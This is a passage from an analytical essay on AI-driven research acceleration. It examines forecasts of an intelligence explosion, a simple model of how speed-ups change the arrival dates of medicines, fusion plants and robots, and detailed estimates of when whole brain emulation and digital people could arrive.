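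| Source | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Field and colleagues | AI builds better AI without people, and its abilities grow exponentially |
| METR's pilot | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Years of AI progress happen in months or less |
| AI Impacts | All technological progress becomes over ten times faster within five years |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI's abilities become infinite at a finite date |

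Only AI Impacts' version concerns technology in general. A person could expect the first three and still forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent. Loose definitions also make some people think the event has already happened. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In the poll, 26 percent said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21 percent expected it within two years.

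The interviewed AI researchers mostly discussed bottlenecks within AI research, such as computing power and judgement, whereas the economists stressed the later step of getting firms to adopt the technology. If both groups are right about the part they know best, AI research could speed up severalfold while TFP growth rises only from 1 to 2.5 percent.

In their survey, Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement about long-run growth comes from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about how capable AI will become, not about economics. Karger and colleagues also find that opinions vary much more within each profession than between them, so the contrast between economists and AI researchers is easy to exaggerate. A weakness of their test is that two people can read the same scenario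 and imagine different machines. One may picture AI that costs about as much as a human worker, and another may picture AI at a thousandth of the price. Karger and colleagues would count the resulting difference between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

Professional incentives can bias forecasts in either direction. Some of the researchers interviewed pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate, and that strong believers are more likely to join them. But one PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being seen as cranks, and a researcher at an AI company thought these academics might lose funding. Company staff also see unpublished results, so their forecasts may contain real information as well as bias. Clark's 60 percent therefore deserves some weight, but it would deserve more if Anthropic published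 the evidence behind it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Later that year, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was found with Claude in November 2026.

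In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges that recent benchmark results show the median expert substantially underestimated progress. However, Grace and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment website or fine-tune a language model by 2028, a forecast that now looks about right or slightly late.

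This record partly reflects which forecasts can be scored so far. If an event forecast for 2040 happens in 2026, the forecast was too late, but if the event won't happen until 2070, nobody can know yet that the forecast was too early. Forecasts with a deadline that has passed, such as the one about the Olympiad, avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

Some forecasts of fast progress have also missed. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would start in 1978. The AI Futures Project shifted its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years during 2025, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of the shift to improvements in the model rather than to new evidence about AI. The date is not very secure, since changes to the model alone can move it by years.

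The underestimates are a good reason to expect particular AI abilities sooner, but a much weaker reason to raise forecasts of economic growth. In the years up to 2025, AI repeatedly beat expectations while American total factor productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year. That growth rate is consistent with both slow adoption of AI and the early part of an explosive growth path.

Nobody has a track record of predicting growth after machines take over research, because this has never happened. Karger and colleagues' forecasts for the rapid scenario can be tested only if AI reaches the level described in that scenario by 2030, and even then nobody will be able to check the figures for 2045 to 2049 for another fifteen years or more.

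## How a research speed-up would change the dates of new technologies

Knowing that research would go ten times as fast is not enough to predict when a particular medicine or power plant would arrive, because the date also depends on how much work the technology still needs and how much of that work can go faster.

### From a speed-up factor to a date

Suppose a technology is 100 years away at the present pace. If everything it needs goes ten times as fast from now on, it arrives in 10 years. If 20 of the 100 years are steps that nobody can hurry, only the other 80 shrink, and it arrives in 28 years. With *H* years of work that can go faster, *F* years that can't, and a speed-up factor of *s*, the wait is

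*F* + *H* / *s*

The wait never falls below *F*, which is 20 years here. Raising the factor from 10 to 100 saves about seven years, and raising it from 100 to a million saves less than one.

A real speed-up would probably build up gradually. If the factor starts at one and grows continuously by 30 percent a year, *T* years bring

(e^(0.3*T*) − 1) / 0.3

years of progress at the old pace. A hundred years of progress then take about 11 years. The first five bring only 12 years' worth, while the last one brings 27.

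If the speed-up grows over time, the arrival date also depends on when the slow steps occur. If the 20 years of slow steps come last, the technology takes about 31 years. If they come first, research elsewhere is 400 times faster by the time they end, and the remaining 80 years of work take about ten weeks.

The method assumes that people can estimate how many years of work remain at the present pace. That is reasonable for a battery that improves by a few percent a year, but much less so for a technology that still needs an idea nobody has had. In such cases, a range better reflects the uncertainty. If a technology is 50 to 200 years away at the present pace and no step takes a fixed amount of time, a tenfold speed-up would put it 5 to 20 years away.

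The calculation also assumes that funding and demand persist, but investors may abandon a technology if something cheaper arrives first. The speed-up factor must also be specific to the field. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is not a basis for predicting when a cancer drug will arrive.

### A compressed century in biology

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applied this kind of reasoning to biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that "powerful AI" would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after such AI first exists. He defines it, there and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He also expects it to run experiments, through robots or human assistants, as well as analyse data.

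Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a large increase in the number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists noticed CRISPR sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for editing genes.

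The discovery of CRISPR and the scientists who make several major discoveries are some evidence that biology is short of good ideas, but hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. CRISPR stands out because it worked, and nobody has counted the bacterial oddities that looked equally promising but would have produced nothing useful. Scientists with several major discoveries also tend to have large laboratories and generous funding, so we can't tell from their record how much talent contributed.

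Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Experiments and new equipment need a certain number of attempts, and each attempt takes a minimum time. By the formula above, a century of progress can fit into ten years only if the unavoidable waiting totals less than ten years. If it totals five, the other 95 years of work must go 19 times as fast.

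A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay objects that Amodei seems to assume that AI will stop improving at slightly above the level of the best humans. Amodei expects further improvement but thinks it will matter less than people imagine, because other limits take over. The formula partly supports him, since a tenfold increase in the factor, from 19 to 190, would only cut the time needed for the century's progress from ten years to 5.5.

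Testing medicines is the hardest case for Amodei's forecast. Animal tests, trials and review now take 11.5 years on average, longer than the whole period the forecast covers. He thinks they could take about one year, because trials are slow mainly when drugs barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he argues that two months would have been enough.

The statistics of trials partly support Amodei's prediction, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But a trial for a slow disease must still run long enough for the disease to develop. The COVID trials could finish quickly because infections were common and appeared within weeks. Amodei notes that if scientists doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet. His prediction is therefore much more plausible for vaccines and acute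 illnesses than for dementia or ageing, unless researchers find an early sign of benefit that regulators trust.

### A century of all technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Using the standard idea production function, they calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year, to produce a century of progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario, once AI's research effort matches that of all human researchers, it grows fivefold every year. Over a decade it grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, though that decade might begin a few years after AI matches human research effort.

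They then allow for laboratories, equipment and physical labour, which they take to be 30 percent of research effort. This hardly changes their conclusion, because they assume an elasticity of substitution of one between thinking and these physical inputs, which means that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With an elasticity of one half and their other assumptions unchanged, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold and speed up progress about 2.5-fold. Speeding up progress tenfold would then require more than six times as much equipment and physical labour from the start.

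In a footnote they credit to Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if experiments have to be done one after another. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only 13 times as fast, even if ideas do not get harder to find. They accept that their case is then no longer clear.

They first respond to such limits by arguing that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine stood still. That may save the claim about the average, but it makes the claim nearly useless for predicting when a medicine will arrive. They also expect AI to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the rest. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, though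 how quickly they could do so would depend on how fast people or machines can build things.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that physical production could also accelerate once robots build more robots and the factories that make them. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them work on making new factories, so their number doubles about every two and a half years.

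AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates a faster rate, using the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about a similar calculation, gives the same figure and claims that it holds even under heavy regulation.

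These doubling times apply once machines can do nearly all physical work, and reaching that point may well be the slow part. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become good enough to create almost unlimited demand. A new factory would then take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Parts would also run short. Humanoid joints need precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement, and the world makes only enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

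If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. One reason for caution is that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, even with enormous government funding.

Denain and Rivière's estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, so it can be the starting point for the faster growth described in the other calculations. Suppose production reaches 5 million a year at the end of 2030. If it then doubles every year, factories will have made a billion robots by early 2038. If it doubles every two and a half years, they will reach a billion in mid-2045. Starting from 10 million a year instead would bring the 2038 date forward by only a year. Both dates depend on robots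 becoming capable enough by the end of 2027, which Denain and Rivière assume rather than predict.

### A medicine, a fusion plant and a robot

The table applies the method to a medicine for a disease that biologists understand poorly, a nuclear fusion power plant, and a robot that can do most manual work. In this scenario, research goes ten times as fast and nothing else changes. The 11.5 years for testing the medicine is the current average, but the other figures are guesses, so the comparison between columns is more useful than any single date.

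| Years needed (present pace → faster research) | Medicine | Fusion plant | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that can go faster | 35 → 3.5 | 20 → 2 | 15 → 1.5 |
| Slow tests and approval | 11.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Construction | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total to first use** | 46.5 → 15 | 36 → 18 | 18 → 4.5 |
| Adoption | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| **Total to widespread use** | 51.5 → 20 | 56 → 38 | 28 → 14.5 |

The same tenfold speed-up in research would cut the wait for the first robot to a quarter, for the first medicine to about a third, and for the first fusion plant only to half.

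Once research is ten times as fast, shortening the medicine's trials would help more than speeding up research further. Making research a hundred times as fast would cut the wait from 15 years to about 12. Cutting tests and approval to two years instead would reduce it to 5.5 years. Construction adds no delay because the company can build its factory during the trials. Adoption is also fairly quick because, as Amodei points out, doctors and patients generally use new medicines once they exist.

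Fusion is slower because developing it includes building a test machine. The table allows eight years to build and run the machine, and two for a licence. If the first machine fails and the engineers need another, the first plant arrives after 26 years instead of 18. Better simulation might save those eight years by making the second machine unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that ordinary power plants take one to three years to build, ignoring permits, so six years for the first plant of a new kind may be too long.

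Even so, one plant supplies very little of the world's electricity, and most of the 20 years for adoption would be spent building many more. The assumption about demand is also weakest for fusion. If robots make solar farms and batteries much cheaper, investors may no longer want a fusion plant by the time engineers can build one.

The robot needs little approval for use in warehouses and factories, and much of the research is on control, part of which engineers can do in simulation. Most of the time before widespread use would be spent waiting for factories to build it, parts and customers.

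### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption is the main limit for AI too. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument as a series of steps, from invention to products, then to people choosing to use them, and finally to changes in organisations, laws and habits. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and the effects unfold over decades. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, the code editor built on it is the product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are the early adopters.

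Narayanan and Kapoor restated the case in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much economic effect. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claim this would remain true even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could expand testing. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not, and should not, let such experiments multiply quickly.

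AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, rather than the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to buy official AI tools, but in one study 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models for research. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might also learn from far less experience than current AI needs.

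The reply is convincing about AI as a research tool. A chatbot needs no new building and often no permission, so slow institutions are unlikely to keep the speed-up factor low for long. The reply is much weaker for the products of research, because doctors cannot try an unapproved medicine as casually as a chatbot and individual enthusiasts cannot install fusion plants.

The point about teenagers also overlooks the difference between learning to drive and proving that a car is safe. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car does no worse than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would take three years, and ten thousand would take about four months. The test goes faster if the public accepts more untested cars on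 the road, which is the social cost Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Each side's account fits a different date, either a technology's first use or its widespread use. One permissive country or impatient company can bring about first use, but widespread use comes only when more typical buyers and regulators accept the technology.

### Changes in the order of arrival

In the table, the fusion plant arrives ten years before the medicine at the present pace, but three years after it when research goes faster. When some kinds of work speed up more than others, technologies that need mostly thought and calculation move ahead of those that need long tests or large buildings. The order can change again because early technologies affect later ones. If robots halved the time needed to build the fusion plant, it would arrive after 15 years, at the same time as the medicine.

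The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one protects people from another. Suppose a new biological weapon is 40 years away, and faster research could shorten all but one of those years. A vaccine against it is 30 years away, but ten of those years are trials and factory construction, which faster research would not shorten. At the present pace, the vaccine arrives ten years before the weapon. With research ten times as fast, the weapon arrives after 4.9 years and the vaccine after 12.

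The order reverses once the speed-up factor exceeds

(39 − 20) / (10 − 1)

or about 2.1. The top is the difference in work that can go faster, and the bottom is the difference in fixed years. A modest acceleration is enough to expose people to the weapon for a time without a vaccine, and a larger one makes that time longer.

Slow adoption tends to widen the gap. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI's economic effects to be slow, point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. A defence such as a vaccine, however, protects a population only after millions of people have taken it.

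Laws and public decisions are also hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by imagining a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules cause some of the delay. For example, the American drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it met to consider the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

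Governments could shorten some of the slow steps by preparing before they know exactly what they will need. They could maintain networks of hospitals ready to start a trial, keep spare vaccine factories and agree in advance on emergency rules. If this cut the vaccine's fixed time from ten years to three, the vaccine would arrive after five years, about a month after the weapon. But governments would have to pay for most of that capacity before research sped up.

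## When digital people could arrive

Almost nobody is working on digital people, whereas medicines, power plants and robots each have an industry. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Some of the work is analysis that machines could speed up greatly, but the rest involves slicing tissue and running thousands of microscopes.

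### What copying and speed would allow

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the standard digital person as a simulation of a particular human in a virtual environment. The simulation would react to virtual hunger or a full virtual inbox as the original human would. A plain virtual office with a browser and a keyboard would be enough for most remote work, and a digital person could also learn to control a robot. Karnofsky thinks the ability to copy digital people matters far more than escaping death, which is what popular stories about them mostly focus on.

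A company with one digital engineer could have a thousand as soon as it had enough computers to run them. At a hundred times human speed, each would do a year's work in under four days. A digital person could also make temporary copies that ran fast until they finished a job and then retired at a slower speed. Processes outside the computer would not speed up, though. A digital biologist running at a hundred times human speed would wait what felt like a hundred days for cells that take one day to grow.

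Karnofsky also expects digital people to transform social science, because they could experiment on themselves. A digital person unsure whether to change career could make two copies, let each try one option for ten years at high speed, and compare them about five weeks later. This would control for upbringing and temperament, which ordinary studies rarely manage. The result's accuracy would still depend on how well the virtual world imitated real employers and colleagues. If the copies are conscious, one of them would also have to live through the worse choice.

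### Imitation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction between simulation and emulation from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation matches what the original does, so a program could simulate a person without working like one. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of the behavior, at some chosen level of detail.

A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It may copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or say that it was missing.

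To build an emulation, researchers have to preserve and scan a brain, trace its wiring from the images, work out how each cell behaves, run the resulting model and check it against the original. The last two steps also need recordings of living brains, since researchers cannot observe how cells respond in a dead one.

### Scanning the tissue

Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. The images have to resolve details of 10 to 20 nanometres because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide. A fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections, so even rare damage can make it impossible to trace.

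The table gives the position in September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Raw images (terabytes) | Wiring diagram | Work done or needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 4 to 12 | Complete, several times | 15 years for the first, by hand |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 | Complete | 33 person-years of checking |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | 0.2% scanned | 80 to 250 microscope-years |
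| Human | 86 billion | 2 to 2.8 billion | Under a millionth scanned | About 300,000 microscope-years |

The range for the mouse comes from two estimates, one of about 20 microscopes working for four years and one of 40 to 50 microscopes working for five years. The human figure is equivalent to 30,000 microscopes working for a decade.

The cost of a finished wiring diagram has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 for the larval zebrafish, whose brain has about 100,000 neurons. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. An estimate for the human brain based on microscope time is similar, at $2.6 trillion to $13 trillion for running 30,000 microscopes for ten years at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour each. Both estimates are rough, and the one based on cost per neuron is probably too low because mammalian neurons are larger and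 harder to trace than those of zebrafish larvae.

Better engineering could greatly reduce these figures. The fastest electron microscopes take up to 3.6 billion measurements a second in bursts, but average only 100 to 200 million once stoppages and sample changes are included. Software that could trace fibres from images at 25 nanometres instead of 10 would cut the number of measurements almost sixteenfold.

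Another possibility is expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed tissue in a gel and swell it until its details are visible under a light microscope. One such system costs around $200,000 and can image a whole mouse brain in a day, though far too coarsely to trace every connection. A sharper version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years, not much more than with electron microscopes. The method can also label particular proteins. Nobody has tried it on anything close to the size of a human brain.

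### Tracing the wiring

Turning images into a wiring diagram is the step that AI has changed most. Software follows each fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. In a 2018 study of the fly brain, reconstructing one neuron took about 11 hours of human work. In the later project that finished mapping the brain, people spent about 19 minutes checking each neuron.

Human tissue is harder. In the largest sample so far, about one cubic millimetre from a patient's temporal cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of some 16,000. At that speed, checking a whole human brain would take 150 million people one year. That is impractical for people, but automated research should do this kind of work well, because it needs only images and computing power. According to Zanichelli and colleagues,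 recent software makes at least ten times fewer errors of the most important kinds, which reduces the cost of checking to about the cost of taking the images.

Labelling neurons with proteins can also make them easier to trace. The research organisation E11 Bio gives neurons distinctive combinations of proteins, which act as barcodes. If a section goes missing, software can match the fragments on either side. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. The method relies on delivering genes to the living brain, which is much harder to justify in a person than in a mouse.

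### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has yet produced a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. The best models crawl and respond to simple cues. This is the strongest evidence that scanning a brain is not enough to emulate it.

One reason is that neurons also communicate outside their wiring. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons release chemicals that act beyond the synapses, the contact points between cells. Electron microscope images contain little information about these chemicals or the receptors that detect them.

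Recording a living brain would supply much of what is missing, but no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain, half of the worm's neurons and 1 percent of the mouse's. Light scatters in tissue, so recordings of single cells reach only roughly the outermost millimetre of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete single-cell recordings of human brains will never be possible.

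A human emulation would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure and molecules. Researchers hope to learn the rules in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure a cell's behaviour as well as its structure and molecules, and then apply them to larger brains. More thinking would help find the rules, but the measurements involve live animals, and nobody knows which details matter. If the behaviour of a human neuron depends on something that has no equivalent in a fly, part of the work has to wait for experiments on mice or on human tissue removed during surgery.

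### How close the fly is

The fly is the best test of how much a brain's wiring can predict. Philip Shiu, who is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues built a model of the fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, so that simulated sugar on the taste cells activated a feeding neuron about as strongly as in a real fly. The model then matched 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming.

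The result is impressive for such a simple model, and it makes it less likely that every molecule matters. But the circuits for feeding and grooming are among the best understood in the fly, and the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it has no direct electrical connections between cells and almost none of the slower chemical signals. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include interacting chemical signals, connections that grow and disappear, and neurons with several parts that behave differently. None of the models they rate scores highly on all their criteria.

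A video of a lifelike virtual fly would be weak evidence of an emulation. Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to make a detailed simulated fly walk and fly realistically, without copying a fly's brain. Anyone who claims to have emulated a fly has to show that the copied wiring produces the behaviour. One good test, which Shiu's team used, is to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and compare the results.

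### Running and checking the model

Computers can already run networks as large as a human brain, but slowly. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Their model took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of activity, so simulating a day would take two to four months. They estimated the connections from ordinary brain scans, and the simulation was a test of computing rather than a copy of a particular person.

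Karnofsky guesses on Cold Takes that 2021 hardware might be enough for a digital person. He relies on the estimate of 10^15 operations a second mentioned earlier, which was within a factor of ten of what a $10,000 computer could then do. The high-end estimate is ten million times greater, and hardware to meet it would have cost about a trillion dollars.

These figures are for the computation needed to match what a brain does, and reproducing its internal workings is likely to take more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, emulating a person would take 26 to 340 times as many operations a second as Karnofsky's preferred estimate. The emulation would also fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Chips and software will improve,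 but the first digital people could be slow and very expensive to run.

Checking a brain model may be harder than running it. Different settings of the cells and connections can produce similar overall activity, so a model can match the available recordings for the wrong reasons and fail in new situations. Researchers can find such errors in a fly by switching individual neurons on and off, but they cannot do that throughout a human brain. Behaviour alone would not show whether the model's mechanism was right.

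### A worked estimate

The estimate below is for the first emulation of one human brain, with work starting in 2030. Each stage begins after the previous one ends. The ten-year figure for scanning assumes 30,000 microscopes, and the other figures are guesses.

| Stage | Years that can go faster | Years that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in animals how structure determines a cell's behaviour | 30 | 10 |
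| Developing microscopes and tissue preparation | 12 | 3 |
| Building the scanning plant | 0 | 5 |
| Scanning the brain | 0 | 10 |
| Tracing, modelling and checking | 18 | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** | **30** |

At the present pace the work takes 90 years. If automated research makes the first column go faster from 2030, the dates change as follows:

| Scenario | First human emulation |
|---|---|
| Present pace throughout | 2120 |
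| Research 10 times faster, building and scanning unchanged | 2066 |
| Research 100 times faster, building and scanning unchanged | 2060 |
| Research, building and scanning all 10 times faster | 2052 |

Automated research brings the arrival of digital people forward by more than half a century, even if scanning can't be sped up. Once research is automated, faster building and scanning saves about 13 more years, more than twice as much as making research another ten times faster. The engineering gains described above make faster scanning quite plausible, provided someone pays for the facilities.

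Starting the scan without waiting for the animal research would also bring the date forward 13 years, from 2066 to 2053. But the scan would begin before anyone knew which molecules it had to record. If it missed an important one, the team would have to start again with a different brain.

The 2120 date is the least reliable because it assumes that the field stays tiny. Governments could hire ten times as many brain researchers even without AI, and automated research would make such growth much easier. The chips of early 2026 could in principle run ten million virtual researchers. If one in a thousand of them worked on emulation, they would outnumber the people now working directly on it by twenty to one.

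Some digital people might not need a brain scan, since Karnofsky allows for minds that weren't copied from a brain and may differ a lot from today's humans. If AI researchers found a way to design such minds directly, the years of building and scanning would be unnecessary, and digital people could arrive soon after research is automated. Their arrival date therefore depends partly on whether the term means a copy of a particular human or any software with a comparable mind.

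### Existing forecasts

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He does not give odds for digital people, but he writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that transformative AI could quickly lead to them or to something equally significant.

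It is doubtful that digital people would arrive "quickly." In the estimate above, a scanned human arrives 36 years after research becomes ten times faster, or 22 years after if building and scanning speed up as well. If research is automated in 2060, the middle of Karnofsky's range, a scanned human would arrive in the 2080s or 2090s. Digital people could come within a few decades, as he expects, only if research is automated earlier, which now looks more likely than it did in 2021, or if the physical steps progress much faster.

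### Which comes first, emulations or AI researchers

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which inspired much of Karnofsky's account, describes an economy in which the workers are emulations. They can do nearly any job a human can, and their number grows as fast as factories can build computers. This could cause the jump to a faster growth mode that Hanson had predicted from economic history. In his version, scanning comes before human-level AI, and emulated scientists then speed up research.

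Karnofsky expects the opposite order, and the evidence now favours him. In August 2026, Anthropic rated AI as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research, whereas the largest piece of mammalian brain whose wiring has been densely mapped is about the size of a grain of sand. AI also became useful for research long before it could do all of it, while a brain emulation can't do any job until almost every step of the emulation process works.

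If AI already does the research, emulations add much less to growth than Hanson expected, because the economic feedback loop is already running. Emulations would compete with AI for the same chips and, on the figures above, would need far more computing power per worker, so a company that wanted another thousand researchers would usually buy AI.

Emulations could still matter if AI left some tasks undone. These might be tasks that depend on human judgment, or jobs where customers want to deal with someone who has lived a human life. Suppose people still have to do 5 percent of research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is one half. By the earlier formula for bottlenecks, unlimited AI labour can raise research effort at most 400-fold. If emulations took over four fifths of those tasks, the limit would rise to 10,000-fold. But emulations would add little if AI could learn the tasks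 during the decades before the first emulation arrives.

### Whether an emulation would be a person

Karnofsky argues that an accurate enough emulation would be conscious. He imagines replacing his neurons one at a time with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. His behaviour would never change, so he would never remark that his experience was fading. He concludes that it would not fade, and that moving the finished network to a computer would make no difference.

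The weak point is inferring what he would feel from what he would say. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can agree that the altered brain would report the same experiences and still deny that it had them. Cold Takes cites a survey in which 56.5 percent of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and 27.1 percent rejected it. Karnofsky expects most physicalists to agree with him about simulated humans, but that is his impression of the field, and the figures he cites do not measure physicalists' views on that question.

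An emulation could also be conscious without being the person it was meant to copy. In flies, chemical signals called neuropeptides regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. If similar signals shape human temperament, an emulation with the right wiring but the wrong chemistry might keep someone's memories and have a different character.

Neither doubt would make emulations less useful as workers, since an unconscious copy could do the same job. The doubts matter more for what people may do to emulations. Without legal protection, whoever owned the computers could experiment on copies or force them to work. But legal protection could delay the first successful emulation, because developers normally restart faulty software as often as they like and could not do that so freely if the law treated each failed attempt as a person.
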